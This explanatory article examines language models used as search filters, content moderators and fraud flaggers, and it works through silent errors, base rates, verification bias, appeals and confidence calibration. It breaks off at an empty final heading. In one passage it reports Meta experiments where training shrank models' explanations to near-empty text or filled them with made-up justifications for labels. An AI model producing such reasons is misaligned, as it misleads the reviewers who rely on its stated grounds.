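# Language models as search filters and fraud flaggers: silent errors, misplaced trust and the problem of appeal

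## What it means to let a language model filter, rank or flag

Search services, online platforms, banks and public offices handle more documents, posts and payments than their staff can review, so they use software to sort them. A filter removes or hides some items and lets the rest through. A ranker puts items in order, and in practice people don't see the ones it places low. A flag marks a person, an account, a post or a transaction as suspect. In the last few years, organisations have begun to use language models for this work. These are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and respond in words to a written instruction, the prompt. The model's answer on one item, such as "relevant", "violates the rules" or "suspicious", is its verdict.

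Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* describes how the company used its Gemini models to screen advertisements in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that sort content under any policy a developer writes. Their design follows that of a tool OpenAI already used to block unsafe images and videos. In March 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced a shift towards using AI to enforce its content rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools run on large language models.

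### Why organisations use them

The most obvious reason to let a language model filter, rank or flag is volume. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services, platforms must file a "statement of reasons" for their moderation decisions. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded about 3.8 billion of these statements over 180 days in 2026, or about 21 million a day, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. That share includes all automation, even old keyword filters, so it doesn't measure how much of the work language models do.

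Human reading is also slow and expensive. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) describes a research exercise in which people judged whether documents answered a search. Judging more than 86,000 documents for 50 search topics took over 700 hours and about 15,000 dollars, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document. The paper rates a language model "very cheap" compared with any paid human assessor. Language models still cost more to run than older software, though. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy-reading models are hard to run on all of a platform's content because of the time and computing power they need. In some of its recent launches, this kind of checking used as much as 16% of total compute.

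Meta (2026) claims that its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. That claim doesn't establish how well the systems work in each language. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) lists poorer performance outside English among the reasons why few platforms yet let such models work alone. Meta also wants to move repetitive reviews of graphic content from people to machines. Critics may find this the hardest reason for using models to dismiss, since the work harms the people who do it.

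### The path of one item

The path from input to decision is best documented for a social media account. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) includes a template of the prompt, which combines an instruction, the policy and the content under review. For an account, the content consists of the user name, biography, stated country, number of followers and some recent posts. The template breaks the policy into steps, each with a question, and asks for a true or false answer at the end.

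The model returns a passage of reasoning, a label (violation or no violation) and a probability. The system treats the account as a violation and acts when the probability reaches a threshold τ that the operator has already set, so that P(violation | prompt) ≥ τ, where τ lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues choose τ by testing values on a validation set, a batch of cases with known answers, until the errors fall within a target.

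When a model writes out its reasoning first, it has often stated its conclusion before it produces the label. The label probabilities then bunch near 0 and 1, so moving the threshold changes little. Liu and colleagues get a more graded score by running the same case several times and averaging the results. That score is not necessarily calibrated, meaning it may not match how often the verdict is right.

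The platform then removes the post, suspends the account or puts the case in a reviewer's queue. Google suspends advertisers' accounts immediately and without warning for violations it classes as egregious. It suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025 for violations of all severities, according to Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads*.

In the EU, a hosting service must tell users when it removes or restricts their content, and why, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Users can then appeal. Under the rule for appeals, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, qualified staff must supervise the decision, and a platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means". Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's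 *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Ranking a search result takes fewer steps. The model receives a query and a document, with a prompt to judge whether the document answers the query. Faggioli and colleagues distinguish several forms that the verdict can take: yes or no, a grade, a preference between two documents, or a judgment with an explanation. They were writing about testing search engines, but a live ranker can use the same forms. The threshold may be a minimum grade or the bottom of the first page of results. An ordinary low ranking generates no notice to the searcher or the document's author, so neither has anything to appeal.

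Suppose a bank gives a language model a payment's amount, time and payee, the customer's recent history and the note typed with the transfer, and asks whether the payment looks suspicious. If the model's score is above a threshold, the bank holds the payment or alerts an analyst, who may then file a suspicious activity report, which is a confidential report to the authorities. The customer may notice a delay or, later, a closed account, and can complain about either, but he can't rebut a report he doesn't know exists. *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes a similar use in advertising, where Google's language models helped to spot illegitimate payment information while advertisers were setting up their accounts.

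### Errors in 100 payments

In a simplified example, a model screens 100 payments, 10 of which are money laundering (the real share would be far smaller). The model flags 12 payments, and 8 of them are money laundering.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launders money | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are what the system looks for, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that get one, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The 4 innocent payments in the first column are wrongful flags, or false positives. The 2 laundering payments that passed are misses, or false negatives. In a search engine, a miss is a relevant document that the searcher never sees.

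The model classifies 94 payments in 100 correctly, only four more than a program that never flagged anything would.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If the model flagged 6 payments at a higher threshold, 5 of them correctly, precision would rise to 83% and recall would fall to 50%. At a lower threshold, it might flag 20 payments and catch all 10 launderers, with a precision of 50%. The best setting depends on how bad the bank judges a wrongful flag to be compared with a miss.

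A silent error is a wrongful flag or a miss that nobody notices in the normal running of the system. If the analyst reviewing the 12 flags clears one of the 4 innocent customers and reports the other 3, those 3 won't know about the reports. Nobody will complain about the 2 missed payments either, because money laundering, unlike theft, doesn't leave a customer short of money. The system has then made 6 errors, 5 of them silent. The bank's log shows 12 alerts and 1 correction, so a manager using it would calculate a precision of 92%, when the true figure is 67%, and couldn't calculate recall at all.

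Published figures can hide the same gap. Google's *Ads Safety Report* states that the company blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ran, but that count can't include violating ads that nobody ever caught.

### Rules, trained classifiers and prompted models

Automated filtering is much older than language models. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the music service Spotify, traces moderation back to keyword lists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Such rules catch exact matches and can be defeated by a small alteration, but anyone who reads the list can predict the result.

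Trained classifiers came next. People label examples as violating or acceptable, and training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output fits the labels. According to OpenAI's announcement, the classifier is never given the policy itself and has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled cases. At Meta, according to Liu and colleagues, policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting a few thousand good labels therefore takes several months, and when the policy changes, the old labels may no longer fit it.

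A prompted model skips this stage. The operator pastes the policy into the prompt and can change the rule by editing a sentence, a method Palla and colleagues call "policy-as-prompt". OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models. It also combines the two, using small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content on subjects such as biology and self-harm and sending only that content to the slower model. Relevant content that the classifiers miss never reaches the language model.

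An operator can switch the system on without labelled examples but still needs them to evaluate it. Palla and colleagues compare the model's verdicts with human judgments to find out whether a prompt conveys what the policy means, and Liu and colleagues choose their threshold on a validation set of labelled cases. An operator who never labels anything can't calculate precision or recall and has no good basis for a threshold, but may not notice because the system runs anyway.

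The criterion can also be missing. To train a classifier, someone has to decide hundreds of cases, which tends to expose disagreements about what the rule means. A language model immediately gives a fluent answer when asked whether an account is "suspicious", even if the prompt doesn't define the word, and its training then determines what the word means. The 2025 screening of US humanities grants relied on a similarly loose question.

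Even a carefully written policy controls a model's decisions less than it appears to. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing capitalization and spacing, affected how well models performed. *Case as Judge* (2026) concludes that in moderation, a minor rewording can reverse the decision on a post that hasn't changed. Some of the mistakes in a large set of labels average out, but a flaw in a single prompt has nothing to offset it. According to Neumann and colleagues, instructions from the model's developer also take priority over the operator's, so a policy written as a hard rule is closer to a request.

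The last difference is that a language model gives a readable reason, a paragraph that cites the policy and applies it to the case. A keyword filter can show the word it matched, and a classifier usually gives only a score. OpenAI presents these explanations as a way for developers to understand how the model reaches its decisions. But in the Meta experiments, when Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and had almost no content. When they first trained the model on worked examples, the explanations kept their form, but more of them contained claims that had no basis in the policy and were made up to support the label. The intermediate steps also can't be checked automatically the way a compiler checks code. The experimental results come from models in training, and Liu and colleagues propose rewards that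 grade the reasoning too. Still, a reviewer who finds a reason persuasive has learned little about whether the verdict is right.

### Trusting a model without knowing it

People can decide how far to trust a model's verdict only if they know it made one. The searcher, the official and the person flagged may each be missing a different part of that knowledge.

The searcher doesn't know what the system removed, because a page of ten results looks complete even when a document is missing. Telling the searcher that a language model did the ranking would help only slightly, because they would need to check the documents that the page doesn't show.

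An official may receive a list of names or files without learning that a model produced it. Faggioli and colleagues describe a range of ways to divide work between people and machines, including one in which the model proposes a judgment with an explanation and a person accepts or rejects it. They warn that even then the person may fail to recognise the model's biases. An official who receives only a list is worse placed, since he may take it for a colleague's work. He can't read the prompt, question the threshold or tell how many files the model left out. Palla and colleagues note that organisations have trouble keeping track of changes to their prompts, so even if he asks, the wording behind his list may be impossible to recover.

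The person flagged may not learn that a machine decided, and the law on telling them differs sharply between settings. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a compliance firm's copy of part of the DSA, contains the rule that a platform's notice must include, where applicable, "information on the use made of automated means in taking the decision". A bank customer who is the subject of a confidential report gets no notice. Knowing that a model was involved changes how someone can sensibly object. Someone who believes that a person read the whole file will explain his circumstances, but if he knows that a model read a user name, a biography and a few recent posts, he can ask which posts those were and what the model was instructed to look for.

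## What can be calculated about errors that nobody sees

A bank can't count its silent errors directly, but it can work out how many to expect if it knows how common fraud is and how often its system misjudges fraudulent payments and honest ones. The rates in the example below are invented to keep the sums simple.

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a language model flags 90% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments.

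| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%, and the rest fall on honest payments. Yet the model catches 90% of frauds and classifies 99% of all payments correctly.

### How precision depends on the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the rates alone. The probability that a flagged payment is fraudulent equals the share of payments that are both fraudulent and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged at all. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, which is the share of honest payments that the model flags. Then:

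precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

With the numbers above, this is (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.0009 / 0.01089, or 8.3%.

Suppose the developer tests the same model on a set of payments that is half fraud. The base rate is now 0.5, so precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005), or 98.9%. In both settings, a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by r/f, which is 90. This raises the odds from 1:1 to 90:1 in the test set, and from 1:999 to about 1:11 among live payments.

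It's reasonable to build a test set that is half fraud, since 1,000 payments drawn at random would contain only about one fraud, too few to measure recall. But the precision measured on that test doesn't apply to live payments, where fraud is much rarer. To estimate live precision, the bank should put r and f from the test into the formula with its own base rate. This still assumes that the frauds in the test resemble live ones. The test frauds may be easier to spot, because a developer can only include frauds that somebody has already caught.

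Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor in the performance of a system for detecting break-ins. The same is true of the payments example. Catching every fraud would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas flagging 0.1% of honest payments instead of 1% would raise it to 47%. For half of all flags to be correct, the model could flag only about one honest payment in 1,100.

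A fraud flagger with low precision can still be worth running. Fraud is 83 times as common among the flagged payments as among all payments, so an analyst with time to check 10,890 payments should check the flagged ones. The action that a flag triggers matters much more than the low precision itself. If a flag automatically freezes the account, the bank freezes about eleven honest payers' accounts for every fraudster's.

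### Why checking the flags doesn't reveal recall

Suppose the bank's analysts check every flag and never make a mistake. They find that 900 flags were right and 9,990 were wrong. The bank then knows the system's precision but not its recall, because nobody looked for fraud among the payments that weren't flagged. The analysts' records would look the same if the system had missed no frauds, 900 frauds or 9,000 frauds, although recall would be 100%, 50% or 9%.

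Medical researchers have the same difficulty, because doctors seldom do a biopsy on someone whose scan looks normal. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call this partial verification. They explain that if the test result alone determines who gets checked, precision stays unbiased but recall doesn't. If other information also affects who gets checked, precision can be biased too. A bank whose analysts tend to dismiss flags on long-standing customers without investigating can't assume that the precision they measure on the remaining flags holds for all flags.

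Measuring recall only on the cases that were checked can overstate it by a surprising amount. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of a cancer screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. If researchers count only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

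Begg and Greenes warned in *Biometrics* that leaving out unchecked cases can seriously bias such estimates, and they devised a standard correction. It applies the rate of disease among the checked patients in each group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the checked patients with abnormal scans had cancer, and applying that rate to all 100 patients with abnormal scans gives about 67 cases. One-eighth of the checked patients with normal scans had it, which gives 50 cases among all 400. By this estimate, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of 57%. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, chance alone decided who had a biopsy.

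The correction also depends heavily on a few cases. Cronin and Vickers calculate that if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found 2 cancers, the corrected recall would have been 77%. With 1 cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. They cite a published study of a test for cervical cancer in which 122 of 435 participants had the confirming examination. The study reported a corrected recall of 100%, but it had found no missed cases, and a single one would have cut the figure to 70%. A bank that never checks the payments it has passed can't make the correction, because it has no count of missed fraud to scale up.

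A company that screens payments might count every passed payment as honest unless a customer complains. It would then be checking flagged and passed payments by different standards, which de Groot and colleagues call differential verification. Their example is a test meant to rule out elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were supposed to have an X-ray, while the others got a follow-up phone call after 7 to 10 days. But 181 of those who passed had an X-ray anyway, and when de Groot and colleagues used these cases to correct the results, the test's reliability in ruling out fractures fell below the required 97%. Customer complaints are an even weaker check than phone calls, and they are useless for detecting money laundering.

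### When the decision removes the evidence

Sometimes nobody can check a case afterwards, because the decision itself prevented the outcome. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court finds out whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge releases him, and the released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants.

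D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether loan officers had been right to approve an applicant the software would have refused, but not whether they had been right to refuse one it would have approved, because no loan was made. Similarly, suppose a bank blocks suspicious payments without investigating them and considers a new model that would release 2,000 of them. The number of frauds among those 2,000 could be anything from 0 to 2,000, and the bank's old records can't narrow the range without further assumptions.

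Comparing two systems in live use is easier than measuring either one. D'Amour's article discusses a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomised trial can reveal the difference in accuracy between people deciding with and without AI help, even though many outcomes stay hidden. A bank could use the same idea by splitting its million payments at random between two filters. Each half would contain about 500 frauds, though the bank wouldn't know that. If careful checks confirmed 450 frauds among one filter's flags and 400 among the other's, the bank could estimate that the first filter had missed about 50 fewer, allowing for chance differences between the halves, but not how many either filter had missed.

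### Sampling the payments that passed

The direct way to look for misses is to check some of the 989,110 payments that the model passed. But only 100 of those payments are fraudulent, or about one in 9,900, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain no fraud 74% of the time.

A clean sample like this gives the bank an upper limit on the share of frauds among the passed payments. If that share is p, the chance of finding none among n payments is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who haven't yet had a disaster with an operation and may think they never will. With 3,000 clean payments, the limit is one in 1,000, which allows for about 989 missed frauds among all the passed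 payments. The model caught 900 frauds, so its recall could be as low as 48%.

| Payments checked, no fraud found | Misses still possible | Lowest recall still possible | Chance of a clean sample if there are 100 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 383 | 7,748 | 10% | 96% |
| 3,000 | 989 | 48% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 297 | 75% | 36% |
| 30,000 | 99 | 90% | 5% |

A sample small enough to be practical will probably contain no misses and prove little. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the bank would need to check about 30,000 payments. At half a minute each, that would take 250 hours, and deciding whether a payment is fraudulent probably takes longer than half a minute.

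Lawyers already do this kind of sampling. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents and often uses software to find them. In an elusion test, a party reviews "a random sample from the 'null set'", meaning the documents that matched none of the search terms or that reviewers rejected. The law firm Sidley takes that description from a 2023 decision about emails in a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL. According to FindLaw's copy of the decision, the null set held 590,706 documents, and Deal Genius found two more relevant ones in a sample of 2,397. At that rate, the whole null set would contain about 490, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,800.

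Such samples work best when relevant documents are common. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example with 30,000 relevant documents already found and 100,000 discarded. Reviewers check 383 of the discarded documents and find 5 relevant ones, which implies about 1,300 misses and a recall of 96%. Even with about 3,000 misses, the upper end of the confidence interval, recall would be 91%. As the table shows, a sample of 383 payments in the fraud example could contain no fraud even if recall were only 10%. A sample size taken from legal work is therefore almost useless for fraud.

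The bank can do better by sampling more heavily where it expects to find misses. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed frauds are among the 20,000 passed payments with the highest scores. A sample of 3,000 from that group would turn up about 12 frauds, enough for a rough estimate. But it would contain none of the other 20, which would be spread over the 969,110 payments that the model scored as safe. If the model's scores are misleading, the bank could put nearly all its effort into the wrong group.

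### How reviewers and appeals distort the figures

The calculations so far assume that the people checking the flags are always right. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. Suppose the bank's reviewers confirm all 900 real frauds but also 30% of the 9,990 wrongful flags. They record 900 + 2,997 = 3,897 frauds, and measured precision is 35.8%, more than four times the true figure.

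Reviewers' mistakes also inflate measured recall. Suppose the bank learns that exactly 100 frauds got through. It divides its 3,897 confirmed frauds by 3,997 and reports a recall of 97.5% instead of the true 90%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewing only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling those already marked as relevant or irrelevant by reviewers. For a bank, this means having someone re-examine a sample of confirmed and dismissed flags without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

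Appeals are even less informative. Suppose 5% of the people whose payments were wrongly flagged appeal, about 500 people, and 80% of them win. The bank would then overturn about 400 flags, or 3.7% of all flags. A manager who assumed that the rest were correct would estimate precision at 96.3%, when the true figure is 8.3%.

If only innocent people appealed, the bank would overturn 80% of the flags appealed. If 180 fraudsters also appealed and lost, that share would fall to 59%, although the model's verdicts would be the same. Neither figure estimates how many flags are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those flagged. The bank could also improve its record by making the appeal form harder to find. If only 1% of the wrongly flagged appealed and 80% of them won, it would overturn just 0.7% of its flags. Nobody can appeal a suspicious activity report, so none of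 those flags are overturned, however many are wrong.

### Second reviews that repeat the first mistake

An obvious remedy is to have someone else review each flag. Suppose the reviewer has a 1% error rate and is independent of the model, so he is no more likely to err on payments the model got wrong than on others. He would leave about 100 of the 9,990 wrongful flags standing and wrongly clear 9 of the 900 frauds, but precision would rise to about 90%.

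Suppose the bank gives the flags to a second language model to review, and it repeats the first model's error 80% of the time. The second model would leave 7,992 wrongful flags in place. Even if it confirms every real fraud, precision rises only from 8.3% to 10%.

Testing each model separately could miss this difference completely. If the other model wrongly flags those 7,992 payments and 1,998 other honest payments, its overall false positive rate is 1%, the same as the independent reviewer's. A bank that multiplies the two models' 1% error rates will expect both to wrongly flag the same honest payment one time in 10,000, but it will actually happen 80 times in 10,000. The bank can measure this overlap by giving the second model a batch of flags already known to be wrong and counting how many the model confirms.

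Two models' errors are likely to overlap, because the models may have learned from much the same text, and if both receive the same short record of a payment, neither has the invoice that would explain it. A human reviewer may also repeat a model's error if he sees only what the model received or reads its explanation before deciding. Letting the same reviewer call the customer may therefore help more than giving the same file to a different reviewer.

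Overlap between two filters' misses also makes one way of estimating misses unreliable. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, considers situations in which people take two tests and doctors usually investigate only those with at least one positive result. Suppose two independent filters each catch 900 of the 1,000 frauds. On average, both catch 810, and each catches 90 that the other misses. The bank can then estimate the number that both missed as 90 × 90 / 810 = 10, which is correct, without checking any payment that both filters passed.

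If the filters tend to miss the same frauds, they might instead both catch the same 880, and each catch only 20 that the other misses. The formula then gives 20 × 20 / 880, or less than one missed fraud, when the true number is 80. The bank would find the filters' close agreement reassuring, even though it makes the estimate far too low.

### Estimating the true rate from the flagged rate

If an organisation wants to know how common fraud is, rather than which payments are fraudulent, the share of payments that the model flags is a poor guide. In the example, the model flags 1.09% of payments, nearly eleven times the true fraud rate of 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen made the same point about medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and showed how to correct the estimate.

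Write q for the flagged rate. Flags come from frauds that the model catches and honest payments that it gets wrong, so q = rπ + f(1 − π). Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or exactly 0.1%. Medical papers usually write the formula in terms of specificity (1 − f), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does the same in its short derivation for language models.

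The formula requires the model to do better than chance, so that r is greater than f. It also requires known values of r and f that are the same for live cases as for the labelled cases used to measure them. The base rate can differ between the two. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They measure r and f on answers that people have also graded, and calculate a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of that set. In their simulations, the correction remained unbiased when the share of correct answers changed, but several alternatives didn't. This makes it attractive to an operator whose only labelled set is half fraud.

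But the formula works far better for common things than for rare ones. If the bank estimates f at 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula gives about 2,100 frauds in the million payments, more than twice the true number. If it estimates f at 1.1%, the formula gives a negative number. To estimate f to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence, the bank would have to check the model's verdicts on about 38,000 payments that it knew to be honest. In one case that Lee and colleagues consider, where the judge accepts 30% of answers, about 200 labelled examples give a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, which is narrow enough to be useful for a rate near 30% but not for one near 0.1%.

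This problem affected an early survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* lists several estimates of the share of residents who had antibodies. The survey's own estimate was 1.2% before adjusting for demographics and 2.8% after, while one reanalysis gave a range from 0% to 2.1%. The test's false positive rate was probably about 0.5%, but could plausibly have been from 0.2% to 1.2%. As a result, the probability that a person with a positive test had antibodies could lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

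One upper limit on f requires no labels. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, a study of mass testing in Slovakia, assumed the worst case, that every positive result was false. If a test does no worse than chance, its false positive rate can't exceed the share of people who test positive. To get the tightest limit, the study used the lowest positive rate among 79 counties, with an allowance for sampling error. The bank can likewise be sure, apart from sampling error, that its model flags no more than 1.09% of honest payments. Even this low limit is compatible with a precision of zero, meaning that every flagged payment could be honest.

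The assumption that r and f stay constant is harder to defend. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs and acknowledged that it assumes constant error rates across all of them. The estimate of f is also imprecise, because three errors in 94 pairs are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The researchers' confidence intervals include this uncertainty.

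In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether the rates stay constant. He had language models mark answers to exam questions by two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, the difference r − f for one of the judges, Mistral Large, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than chance. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any mistake in the rest of the formula. When Fiedler measured the error rates once and reused them for both models, one comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. A bank that measures r and f on salaried customers' payments and reuses them for market traders could also be wrong about which group commits more fraud.

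### Confirmed flags as training data

Errors last longer when an organisation uses its old decisions to train or test its next model. If the bank whose reviewers confirmed 3,897 flags labels those payments as fraud and everything else as honest, 2,997 of its fraud labels, or 77%, are wrong, and the 100 missed frauds are labelled honest. A new model that learns these labels well will flag the kinds of honest payments that the old model and the reviewers got wrong, and pass the kinds of fraud that they missed.

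Testing the new model on the same labels won't reveal this. A perfect model would flag all 1,000 frauds and nothing else, but it would match only 900 of the 3,897 fraud labels, so its measured recall would be 23%. The 100 frauds that everyone else had missed would count as false positives, so its measured precision would be 90%. A model that exactly copied the old decisions, mistakes included, would score 100% on both, so the bank would reject the perfect model if it chose between them on these scores.

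Discarding the unchecked payments doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that the cases with known outcomes differ from the whole population, and that researchers can't adjust for the difference if the people deciding relied on unrecorded information. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments often fail even when the records are complete. For example, if the old system never flagged a certain kind of payment, there are no checked examples of it to give more weight to.

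De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to make up for some of the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers patients whose treatment decisions make it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It uses experts' best guesses for these uncertain cases and evaluates them separately from cases with known outcomes. Both approaches are sensible when an outcome is unobservable, but they depend on the experts' judgment. If every analyst at the bank wrongly believes that a certain kind of transfer is suspicious, their decisions will be consistent, and the new model will repeat the mistake.

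A bank can usually still investigate a payment that its model passed, whereas nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release. The bank could fully check a small random share of payments, whether or not the model flagged them, and keep the results separate from those of ordinary flags. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, even 10,000 such checks would find only about 10 frauds, of which the old model would have missed about one. That is too few to train a new model, but the checks would also find about 100 legitimate payments that the old model wrongly flagged, and the bank could use these to test whether the new model wrongly flags them too.

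## Experiments on whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

A bank that can't check every fraud verdict could have the model report its confidence in each one, then act on the high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to an analyst. This works only if wrong verdicts tend to come with lower confidence than right ones.

### Three things called confidence

Confidence can mean an assured tone, as in "this account clearly belongs to a scammer". A model picks up its tone in training, without the operator asking for it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if users prefer assured answers, training on their preferences may make models express more confidence.

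Confidence can also mean a percentage that the model gives when the prompt asks for one. The model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, and it tends to produce round figures, as people do. When Michael and colleagues had models estimate how long people would live, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

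Finally, confidence can mean the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. A language model gives a score to every word that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. If the only possible answers are A and B, with scores a and b, then:

P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If a model gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 0, its probability for A is 95%. An operator can use this probability only if the model's supplier reveals it. Hu (2026) couldn't obtain these probabilities for GPT-5.4 mini in *Safety-Flag*, a test of models as content moderators.

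These measures can disagree because a word's probability is the chance that it comes next, not the chance that the verdict is true. Like Meta's researchers, Michael and colleagues found that word probabilities become distorted once a model has stated its answer in its reasoning. A model could hedge in its explanation, state 80% confidence and still assign the label a probability of 99%.

Stated percentages are often slightly more accurate than word probabilities. Michael and colleagues compared three models and found that the word probabilities tended to be higher than the stated percentages and often matched accuracy a little less well. Hu found stated confidence more accurate for every model. But in another experiment, described below, DeepSeek-R1 did better on word probabilities.

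### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence is calibrated if the verdicts it states with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. If a model states 95% confidence in each of 100 verdicts and 80 of them are right, its confidence is 15 percentage points too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to verdicts with different confidence levels. It sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that is right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

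ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total. All 100 verdicts fall in one bin, so ECE is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15. The result can depend on where the researcher draws the bins, and it doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low.

The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. For the same 100 verdicts, the score is (80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.95²) / 100 = 0.1825, and nearly all of it comes from the 20 errors. A model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability that its verdict is right.

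If the model had stated 80% confidence in all 100 verdicts, its expected calibration error (ECE) would have been zero, but its scores would not have helped an analyst find the 20 errors. A more useful model might state 96% confidence in 50 verdicts, of which 48 are right, and 64% in the other 50, of which 32 are right.

| Stated confidence | Right | ECE | Brier score | Errors left after an analyst corrects the 50 least confident |
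|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all 100 | 80 | 0.15 | 0.183 | about 10 |
| 80% for all 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.160 | about 10 |
| 96% for 50, 64% for 50 | 80 | 0 | 0.134 | 2 |

In the first two rows every verdict has the same confidence, so the analyst has to pick 50 at random. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) notes that researchers use "calibration" both for how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy and for how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The bank's plan depends mainly on the ranking.

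### How overconfident recent models are

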